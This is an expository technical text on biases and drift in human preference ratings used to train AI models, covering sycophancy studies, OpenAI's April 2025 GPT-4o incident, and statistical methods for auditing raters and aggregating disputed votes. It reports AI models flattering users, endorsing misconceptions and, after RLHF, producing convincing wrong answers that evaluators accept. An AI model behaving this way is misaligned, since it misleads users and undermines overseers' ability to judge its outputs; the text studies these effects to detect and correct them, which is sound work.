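*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for a bias toward sycophancy. GPT-4 recorded how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, but raters also favored truthful responses.

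The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and scored the responses with the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. A response that supported the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the sycophantic response, but lost to it 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The sycophantic responses were unusually hard to beat because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with a similar reward model. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

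Optimizing against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, as one would expect from the later analysis by Shapira and colleagues.

A newer test, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates warranted agreement from flattery by having an AI grader judge how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The paper compares Anthropic's 2022 data, votes by visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena, and Meta's Community Alignment. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

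| User's claim | Anthropic, 2022 | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the apparent bias from 2023 may therefore have come from raters rewarding a model for agreeing with users who were right. On moral claims, Anthropic's raters mostly stopped favoring agreement when the claim was invalid, but Chatbot Arena's voters favored it even more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how a project recruits and instructs people explains part of the difference. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The figures don't adjust for the length or other qualities of the responses,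 and the researchers work at Meta, whose dataset comes out best.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from AI or explicit rules could avoid inheriting raters' biases, but AI judges can have the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions trained with rubrics that played those values down. They chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that a rubric can cause the problem but doesn't establish that typical rubrics do.

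### Persuasive wrong answers

Training can also change answers in ways that make raters worse at judging them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports 150 hours of human study in which people judged answers from before and after training on human feedback, and compares their verdicts with known correct answers. After training, people's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24% on a question-answering test and by 18% on programming problems.

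The study used ordinary rewards, unlike earlier work with rewards designed for a model to exploit. If raters can't reliably tell a right answer from a convincing one, training makes convincing answers more common, including some that are wrong. A developer can't assume that its raters' error rate on last year's model still holds for the current one. The size of the effect could be quite different in models from 2026.

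### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The feedback signals came from users, not paid raters, but the case shows how a shared preference can pass through both training and testing.

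The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

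Before the launch, the new version generally did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced staff who knew the Model Spec well and spent a lot of time talking to each new model. They didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

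OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The user test was a poor check on the user ratings used in training because both measured whether people liked the responses. If people like agreement, agreeable responses will do well on both. The expert testers compared the model with a written standard that discourages sycophancy, so they had a better chance of noticing it. But OpenAI does not report how often testers feel that something is off when nothing is wrong, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give such impressions in general.

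In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may catch only the flattery that users tire of. In its fuller account, OpenAI added commitments that don't depend on users' approval. It said that behavior problems could block a launch even when user tests look good, and that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users volunteer for earlier trials. Reducing sycophancy was still one aim of Project Lily in September 2026.

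### Auditing for shared bias

A developer can look for these biases by planting pairs of responses that differ in one feature. For example, two responses might give the same time and the same tip for boiling an egg, one in 40 words and the other in 140. Someone who knows the subject first confirms that the extra words add nothing useful. The developer then adds the pair to the raters' ordinary work without marking it as a test.

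| Bias | What the developer plants | Sign of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The same content, with and without padding | The padded version wins more than half the votes |
| Format | The same text, with and without headings and bullets | The formatted version wins more than half the votes |
| Confident tone | The same factual error, stated cautiously to some raters and assertively to others | Raters mark fewer errors in the assertive version |
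| Agreement | The same two responses, after a prompt in which the user holds one belief or the opposite one | The winner changes with the user's belief |
| Persuasive errors | Wrong answers from the current model to questions with known answers | Raters accept more of them than they did from the previous model |

The rating program should randomly place each response on the left or right and record its position, so that the developer can measure whether raters tend to click on one side.

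If the padded version wins 62% of the time instead of 50%, about 135 independent judgments give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 55% win rate with the same probability takes about 780 judgments. In either case, the judgments should cover many different pairs.

Planted pairs cover only the biases a developer has thought of, so it should also run a regression on the ordinary comparisons:

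P(left response preferred) = σ(b₀ + b₁L + b₂F)

Here L is the left response's length minus the right's, in hundreds of words. F is 1 if only the left response uses bullets, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₀ measures any preference for the left side. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with visible features in place of learned scores.

In a hypothetical project, raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time when it is 100 words longer. The coefficient b₁ is then ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 per 100 words. For a difference of 200 words, the formula predicts σ(0.98), or about 73%. It assumes that each extra 100 words has the same effect on the log-odds, which will no longer hold once raters tire of the padding.

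The developer can add more features, as Sharma and colleagues did, but the effects of related features are hard to separate. They had to report a single figure for the effects of matching a user's stated and implied beliefs, because the separate estimates were unreliable. The effects of length and bullets may also be hard to separate, since answers with bullets are often longer.

#### When a correction removes real quality

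On ordinary comparisons, longer answers often contain more useful information, so the length coefficient will usually be higher than on planted pairs. Suppose it is 0.80 per 100 words instead of 0.49. If response A is 200 words longer than B and wins 80% of the votes, the gap in log-odds is 1.39. Subtracting 2 × 0.49 for length leaves 0.41, so A would still win about 60% of the time. Subtracting 2 × 0.80 leaves −0.21, which makes B the favorite, because the larger correction removes A's advantage from content along with the effect of its length.

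Reward models also became less accurate when Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often for every difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the language model trained with the balanced data wrote much shorter answers and beat the one trained with the original data in 57% of head-to-head comparisons. Developers should therefore test the finished language model before accepting or rejecting a correction.

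Even the coefficient from planted pairs may reflect something people want, since some users may like a slower explanation that adds no new facts. Removing that preference is justified if raters are there to apply a guideline that asks for brevity, but it overrides users' tastes if raters are there to represent them.

Correcting for raters' bias toward agreement requires information about the user's claim. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief, just large enough to keep training from increasing such endorsements. In the earlier example, the penalty would equal the gap of 0.20. This method requires reliably detecting endorsement and knowing which beliefs are false, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version in training. A penalty on all agreement would be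 easier to apply, but it would also punish the model for confirming a user's correct calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead recommend auditing the comparisons by type of claim and reweighting them so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting.

Raters' bias toward an assertive tone is even harder to correct afterwards. A penalty for assertiveness lowers the reward for a confident right answer as much as for a confident wrong one, because the votes don't show which is right. For factual prompts, the developer has to get that information from specialists, or from raters with the time and tools to check.

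## Detecting drift over time

Drift is a change over time in how raters would judge the same response. For example, a bias that most raters share today may be stronger or weaker in six months. Drift is easy to confuse with other changes because the raters, the guidelines and the model may all change during one project, though each of these changes tends to leave a different pattern.

| Source | Pattern in the data |
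|---|---|
| Fatigue within a session | Errors increase as the session goes on and fall after a break |
| One rater grows stricter or laxer over weeks | That rater moves away from colleagues and from their own earlier answers |
| New guidelines | Answers jump when the new version takes effect, mainly on items the changed clause covers |
| Turnover | The average moves, but raters who stayed answer as before |
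| A shift that most raters share | Raters still agree with each other, but judge old items differently |
| Responses that are harder to tell apart | New comparisons produce more ties and disputes, but raters judge old ones as before |

The last row describes a change in the model, which can look like drift. In 2023, Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using newer versions of the model as they became available. Raters could call a response significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). As the model improved, raters chose "negligibly better" for a larger share of comparisons.

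Meta linked this to the better model, which is plausible because two good answers are hard to tell apart. But each batch contained new responses, so we can't tell from the trend alone whether raters also became more hesitant. Agreement between raters can also fall when more comparisons are close. Suppose raters agree on 90% of clear comparisons and 55% of close ones. If the share of close ones rises from 40% to 60%, overall agreement drops from 76% to 69% even though no rater has changed.

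### Evidence from other kinds of rating

Most of the evidence on drift comes from tasks such as labeling images, marking exams and sorting tweets. It can show what kinds of drift to expect in preference data, but not how large they are.

For CIFAR-10H, a dataset of image labels, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures and the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for eighteen workers. One was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply, while another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures doesn't explain the drops.

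Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so such checks can miss a real decline. But the 18 were only 0.7% of all workers, so large drops within a session were rare. Comparing two long answers is more tiring than recognizing a cat, so raters of AI responses may fare worse. Mou and colleagues also cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms and correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning.

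Exam boards have studied drift over longer periods. In 2011 the education researchers George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird analyzed the marking of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant trend for markers as a group, but individual markers' severity varied significantly over time, so a steady average can hide individual changes.

A reviewer's severity also depends on the question. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that reviewers of AI agents differed in severity mainly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether an event had happened, such as a video freezing. A reviewer could also be stricter than a colleague on grades but more lenient about flagging a fault as a deal-breaker. A developer should therefore check for drift separately on each type of question, and may find less of it in rubric criteria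 about events.

#### The Setswana tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana (a southern African language), labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Agreement also fell as the time between a tweet's first and last labels grew.

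| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

With five possible labels, these scores correspond to raw agreement of about 98% in the top row and 72% in the bottom row.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. But the results don't establish that the delay itself caused disagreement. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh, which ran into the end of the semester. The long gaps therefore came late in the project, when the students were probably tired, and the study doesn't compare short and long gaps within the same batch. Conversation between the students may also explain the 0.98. The software hid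 their labels from each other, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and talking.

The students' working speed did not predict their agreement. As the work went on, they more often gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Randomly ordered labels in the dataset's overall proportions would average about 1.6, so runs of this length are weak evidence that anyone stopped paying attention.

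Falling agreement also doesn't show who changed or in which direction. The students would have had to label some of the same tweets again to show that. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend doing this with a small fixed set at the start of every batch.

### Evidence from preference votes

Widely used preference datasets can rarely be tested for drift. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found unstable scores on repeated PRISM items, note that most of these datasets lack repeated items and records of when each rating took place.

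The best evidence from preference votes comes from Chatbot Arena, where the voters are volunteers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The study included only pairs of models with fixed versions. Voters saw two anonymous answers and could choose the better one, call a tie, or vote "both are bad".

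Voters became harder to satisfy without changing their view of which model was better. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But in 2024, which had most of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat.

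Turnover explains only part of this. Among about 24,500 voters who returned over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make a voter harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rise gradually as AI in general improves.

Harder prompts are the main alternative explanation, since people may ask for more as they learn what AI can do. The rise also appeared on easy English prompts and after controls for subject and difficulty. But the data contained no prompt text, so these controls relied on labels that an AI model had assigned. The researchers also identified voters by internet address, which more than one person can share.

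Across the whole site, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the end of the period would score 78% against one from the start. The vote share alone doesn't reveal this improvement because voters became stricter as answers got better, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

This suggests that in a paid project, a record of which response the rater preferred will keep its meaning longer than a grade of 4 out of 5 or a mark of "acceptable", though nobody has yet run the same test on paid raters.

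### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. They suggest that raters who work under sustained stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, may come to favor responses that comfort and validate the user first and give practical advice later.

Their formal argument begins with p₀, the share of unstrained raters who would prefer the comforting response. If a fraction f of judgments comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing that response by δ, the overall share becomes

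p₀ + fδ

With p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the comforting response's win rate rises to 0.53. The Bradley-Terry gap is then ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. If training weights reward heavily, with β = 10 in the earlier formula, this gap multiplies the odds of the comforting response relative to the other by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

Raters who share a vendor and similar conditions may tend to make the same choices, so their judgments, like comparisons that share a prompt, provide less independent evidence. If raters are in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48 independent raters. This correlation makes estimates of the shift less precise but does not change its size, which depends only on f and δ.

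The argument is valid, but nobody has tested whether the effect exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f, δ and ρ for illustration. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little about people who compare responses. The pilot Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would measure the emotional style of three public versions of one model. It could show whether the measures work, but it couldn't trace a model's style to its raters.

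The hypothesis most directly predicts that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure to distressing content. A developer or vendor with the right records could test this by giving the same comparisons to raters with heavy and light recent exposure. It would need to assign the distressing tasks at random, because people who accept them may have different preferences to begin with. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the guidelines.

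### Anchor items and hidden repeats

Anchor items are a fixed set that raters judge again at intervals. A developer might choose 200 comparisons from different subjects, have an adjudicator decide the reference labels, and keep the items out of training and calibration sessions. It would then mix some into the raters' ordinary work every month. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses the same method to monitor AI judges. The items and their human labels never change, so any change in the scores must come from the judge. Developers should therefore treat a new version of an AI judge as a new rater.

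Human raters, unlike AI judges, may remember the anchors, and this could hide a change in their standards. The developer can spread the 200 items over several months, or replace a quarter of them at a time so that each set overlaps with the one before.

Hidden repeats can show whether a rater has changed, but the results have to be compared with that rater's ordinary inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the original label 61 times and the other 67. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert used their own labeling scheme to relabel three Sumerian myths after five weeks to ten months, and agreed with their earlier labels only slightly to moderately better than chance (kappa 0.17 to 0.29).

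Inconsistency becomes drift when the changes mostly go one way. If a rater changes 20 grades, lowering 10 of them doesn't suggest that the rater has become stricter, but lowering 17 probably means something has changed.

The developer should also randomize the order of prompts, because if all the difficult ones come at the end of a session, fatigue and difficulty will look the same. The mix of items should stay similar from batch to batch because, as Zamaraeva and colleagues note, how common a category is can affect how readily people apply it. For every judgment, the developer should record the time, its position in the session, the model version and the guideline version.

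One anchor per rater is too few. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. As an anchor, each person also rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, and its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10. A system used the first round's ratings to select the AI ideas for the second round. These ideas also seemed better, but adjusting for the change in standards removed their advantage.

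That correction is sensible in principle, but its margin of error was about 0.57 points, which is larger than the correction itself. When one participant's rating of the repeated idea changed by less than 4.4 points, the change was within ordinary inconsistency. We therefore can't conclude from the study either that standards rose or that the AI ideas didn't improve.

### A fall from 80% to 71%

Suppose raters match the reference labels on 160 of 200 anchor items in January (80%) and on 142 in June (71%). If these were two separate samples of 200 items, the combined rate would be 75.5% and the standard error of the difference would be

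√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

The drop of 0.09 is about 2.1 standard errors. A change this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

But the items are the same in both months, and an easy item in January is usually easy in June. Treating the samples as independent ignores this. McNemar's test uses only the items on which the result changed. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right:

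z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The drop from 160 to 142 fixes b − c at 18, but the number of changes can vary.

| | Stable raters | Erratic raters |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 136 | 111 |
| Right, then wrong (b) | 24 | 49 |
| Wrong, then right (c) | 6 | 31 |
| Wrong both times | 34 | 9 |
| z | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Chance of so large a change without drift (exact test) | 0.1% | 6% |

The same fall of 9 percentage points is strong evidence of drift if only 30 answers changed, but doubtful evidence if 80 did. The wrong test would therefore make the developer too hesitant to infer drift in the stable raters and slightly too confident in inferring it in the erratic ones.

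McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, which may not be true. If ten raters each judge 20 anchors, one who stops paying attention could account for half of the drop. The developer should look at the changes by rater, and separately at the people who worked in both months. If only newcomers do worse, turnover is the likely cause, and the remedy is better onboarding.

The reference labels need checking too. Suppose that under a new guideline, the shorter of two equally good answers is correct, and this reverses the correct choice on 18 of 200 anchors, all of which raters used to get right. Raters who follow the new rule will score 9 percentage points lower against the old labels. An adjudicator should therefore review the anchors whenever the guidelines change.

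### Changed raters or changed responses

A developer can distinguish a change in raters from a change in the model by having raters judge old items again. Suppose raters call 20% of comparisons too close to judge in January and 35% in June. In June, the developer has raters rejudge a random sample of 400 January comparisons, and they call 24% too close.

Changes in the raters account for 4 points of the 15-point increase (from 20% to 24%), and the new responses account for the other 11 (from 24% to 35%). If 60 of the 400 answers changed, the margin of error on the raters' 4 points is also about 4 points, so the raters may hardly have changed.

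An old model that the developer keeps unchanged can serve as an anchor. Each month, raters judge its responses to new prompts of the same kind, so they can't be influenced by remembering earlier items. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on Chatbot Arena. They estimated each month's change in rater strictness from other models' pairs and subtracted it from a given model's results. After this correction, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

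#### A model with terms for item, rater and period

Educational testing combines these comparisons in the many-facet Rasch model, an extension of a method by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For grades, it takes the form

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = q − s − d − h(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives grade k, q is the quality of the item, s is the rater's severity, and d is how strict raters are in general during that period. h(k) is how hard it is to move up from grade k − 1 to grade k.

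For a simple choice between "acceptable" and "not acceptable", the developer can leave h at zero. If q is 1.5, s is 0.3 and d is 0, the log-odds of "acceptable" are 1.2 and the probability is 77%. If raters in general become stricter and d rises to 0.5, the probability falls to 67%. To check whether one rater has changed while the others have stayed the same, the developer can give that rater a separate s for each period.

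A developer can separate these terms only if raters and items overlap. If June has new raters and new items, low grades could mean strict raters or poor responses. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on every batch. This links the batches, but if the linking raters all become stricter, the responses will seem to have got worse. To estimate the period term d, the developer therefore also needs anchors whose quality they can assume is fixed.

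The formula also helps explain the results from Chatbot Arena. A rater who becomes stricter about both responses subtracts the same amount from each score, so the change cancels out of the gap r(A) − r(B). But comparisons can still drift if raters change how much they value a particular feature, such as length. The developer can detect this by estimating the length coefficient from the earlier regression separately for each month.

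Neither anchors nor this model can detect a bias that has been constant from the start. If strain was already affecting raters when they first rated the anchors, every later check could look stable.

### Retraining, relabeling and keeping versions apart

When fatigue causes drift, the developer should shorten sessions and add breaks, and can relabel the judgments made after errors start to rise in a session. If one rater has moved away from an agreed standard, the developer should discuss specific anchors with that rater before any retraining, since the rater may have noticed something the others missed.

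Before relabeling a large suspect batch, the developer can have raters judge a sample again under the agreed standard, such as 300 of 10,000 comparisons. Suppose hidden repeats show that raters normally change 15% of their answers. If 16% of the answers in the sample change, relabeling the rest would mostly replace one set of inconsistent answers with another. If 30% change, the batch probably follows a different standard, and the developer should relabel at least the kinds of prompt where the changes are concentrated.

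After the guidelines change, raters judge by different criteria than before. The developer should separate the old and new judgments by guideline version and relabel the old items that the changed clause affects. Judgments of unaffected items can usually be pooled across versions, provided ratings of their anchor items haven't shifted.

Sometimes the developer should replace the older ratings. If raters begin to check links and reject answers whose links are broken, their agreement with old reference labels may fall because they have become more careful. Retraining them to match those labels would undo the improvement. But if the raters represent the public, a real change in opinion is part of what the developer wants to measure, so the developer should keep both the old and new ratings, with their dates.

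If the raters have stayed the same and the responses have become closer in quality, neither retraining nor relabeling will help. The developer can instead collect more votes on each comparison, write harder prompts, or send the close cases to people who know the subject well enough to see a difference.

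## Turning conflicting ratings into a training signal

Raters will still disagree about some comparisons after a developer has corrected rating mistakes, fixed the guidelines and relabeled the data affected by drift. Training needs a number for each of these comparisons, and the methods for producing it differ mainly in how much of the disagreement they pass on to the reward model.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet and gets two correct replies, one two sentences long and the other a full page. Six of ten raters prefer the short reply and four prefer the long one.

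### Dropping disputes or taking the majority

The developer can drop this comparison and train only on items where raters agree. That makes sense if most disputes come from rater mistakes and broken prompts. But if they come from hard or contested questions, the reward model learns only from easy cases and has to extrapolate to the rest.

A majority vote keeps the comparison and records the short reply as the winner. This works for questions with one right answer, as long as raters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. When people have different preferences, a majority vote hides how divided they are, because a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split produce the same label. Adding raters makes this worse, because the labels become more one-sided even though opinion hasn't changed. If 60% of people prefer short replies, a three-person panel picks the short one about 65% of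 the time, and a 101-person panel picks it about 98% of the time.

Choosing a single winner also loses information when raters accept several responses. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants gave 625 approvals, and choosing one winner per prompt kept 286 of them. With three raters per prompt, no choice of winners could have kept more than 321, so most of the loss came from allowing only one winner. When raters accept two responses and reject another, the developer can train on the comparisons between each accepted response and the rejected one, and leave the two accepted responses unranked.

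#### Five treatments of the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how such choices affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to grade responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales. About three people graded each of the 1,761 responses, and their grades differed on about 85% of the responses. The researchers then prepared the toxicity grades in five ways and used them to train seven small open models with Direct Preference Optimization. An AI judge scored the toxicity of the models' new responses from 0 to 1.

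| Treatment of disagreement | Grades left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every grade | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the grades and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's grade | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The unanimous items supplied only about a twentieth of the data, which could by itself explain their poor result. On a five-point scale, three raters can easily give three different grades, and the "majority" is then a random pick, which probably explains why majority voting did hardly better than keeping one rater's grade.

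Averaging left only as many grades as majority voting but worked almost as well as keeping them all, perhaps because an average reflects how far apart the grades were. Reducing the five-point grades to a yes or no, and dropping the neutral ones, similarly cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. So a developer that has collected degrees of preference should hesitate to discard them. But the experiment measured success by lower toxicity throughout, and a model can become less toxic without reflecting minority views any better.

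### Weighting raters by reliability

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some raters are much better than others. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard remedy in 1979. Suppose three raters compare two answers about a medication dose. One who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand and the raters err independently, then

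P(A) = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8

In log-odds, a vote from a rater with accuracy q has a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)). This is 2.20 for the rater with 90% accuracy and 0.41 for each rater with 60% accuracy, so the more accurate rater outweighs the majority. It would take six of the less accurate raters to outvote the more accurate one.

Dawid and Skene's method can estimate these accuracies without an answer key. It starts from the majority answers, calculates how often each rater matches them, reweights the votes accordingly, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, so it can also detect a rater who chooses B too readily.

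This works because agreement rates contain information about accuracy. When two raters err independently, their agreement rate a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

In the example, the better rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the other two agree with each other on 52%. Each pair's agreement rate gives an equation relating their accuracies. If all three raters beat chance, the only solution to the three equations is accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%.

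These estimates depend heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose the two weaker raters both trust a confident tone, so they agree with each other on 80% of items, though each is still right only 60% of the time. The same equations now put their accuracy at 89% and the better rater's at 60%. When those two pick B and the better rater picks A, the method gives A a probability of about 2%, when the true probability is 84%. A developer can guard against this by planting items whose answers a specialist has verified and estimating accuracy from those. It should estimate accuracy separately for each field, because a rater who is reliable on code may not be reliable on medicine.

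The method also requires several raters for at least some items. Projects that collect one rating per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did in 2020, can estimate reliability only from a shared pool of comparisons that several people rate.

#### When there is no right answer

When raters differ in taste, the method can turn a 60–40 split into near certainty that the majority is correct. If six raters always prefer short replies and four always prefer long ones, across hundreds of prompts, the majority answer is "short" every time. The method therefore gives the six an accuracy of 100% and the four an accuracy of zero. Any accuracy below 50% has a negative weight, so each vote for the long reply counts as evidence for the short one.

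Nothing in the output shows that this has happened. The estimates converge, and the four look like exceptionally bad raters. So before weighting votes, a developer has to establish that the question has a correct answer. Hidden repeats can't establish this, because a rater with a firm misconception will answer as consistently as one who prefers long replies.

### Keeping the share of votes

A soft label records the share of votes instead of the winner, so the carpet comparison enters training as 0.6 for the short reply. As with the toasts, the fitted gap matches the split, so here it is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Entering the ten votes as ten separate comparisons gives the same gap.

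A developer who trains on soft labels assumes that the share of votes is worth learning and has been measured reasonably well. With three raters per item and a true split of 60–40, all three will agree 28% of the time, so many labels will look unanimous even though raters overall are divided. The reward model can average this out over many similar items, but it can't average out an error that many raters share. If 40% of raters overlook a dangerous dose, a soft label teaches the reward model that the safe answer is only slightly better.

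The split may also disappear later in training. If the language model starts out writing short and long replies equally often, strong training (β = 10 in the earlier formula) multiplies the odds of a short reply by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model ends up writing short replies 98% of the time. The 40% of users who prefer long replies then rarely get them, even though the reward model represents the disagreement accurately.

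#### What one score hides

As with the toasts, the gap can't show how firmly people hold their preferences. It is 0.41 if 60% of raters firmly prefer the short reply and 40% firmly prefer the long one. It is also 0.41 if all raters have the same slight lean and pick the short reply six times in ten. Two different raters agree 52% of the time in both cases, so only hidden repeats would distinguish the two. Firm raters would repeat every choice, while the others would repeat only 52% of theirs.

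The distinction affects whether a developer should build a model that adapts response length to the user. Such a model could satisfy everyone if preferences are firm, but there is almost nothing to gain from adapting if everyone has the same slight lean.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the question the rater was answering. In the paper's example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions learns from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

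Suppose the information benefits the 20% of students with low incomes by 10 points each and annoys the others, who lose 1 point each. Mentioning it gains 1.2 points per student on average, but loses the vote 80% to 20%. Comparisons record which response someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from such votes, even with unlimited data. The exception is when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The scores then rank responses by average benefit.

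They also prove that ordinary reward modeling, with evenly sampled pairs and unlimited data, instead ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that averages how often each option beats each of the others. This can overrule a majority. Suppose the carpet question has three possible replies: two sentences, a paragraph and a page. Sixty percent of raters always prefer the shorter reply. The other 40% prefer the paragraph, then the page, then the two sentences.

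| Reply | Share preferring it to the other two replies | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 60% and 60% | 0.60 |
| Paragraph | 40% (over two sentences) and 100% (over a page) | 0.70 |
| Page | 40% (over two sentences) and 0% (over a paragraph) | 0.20 |

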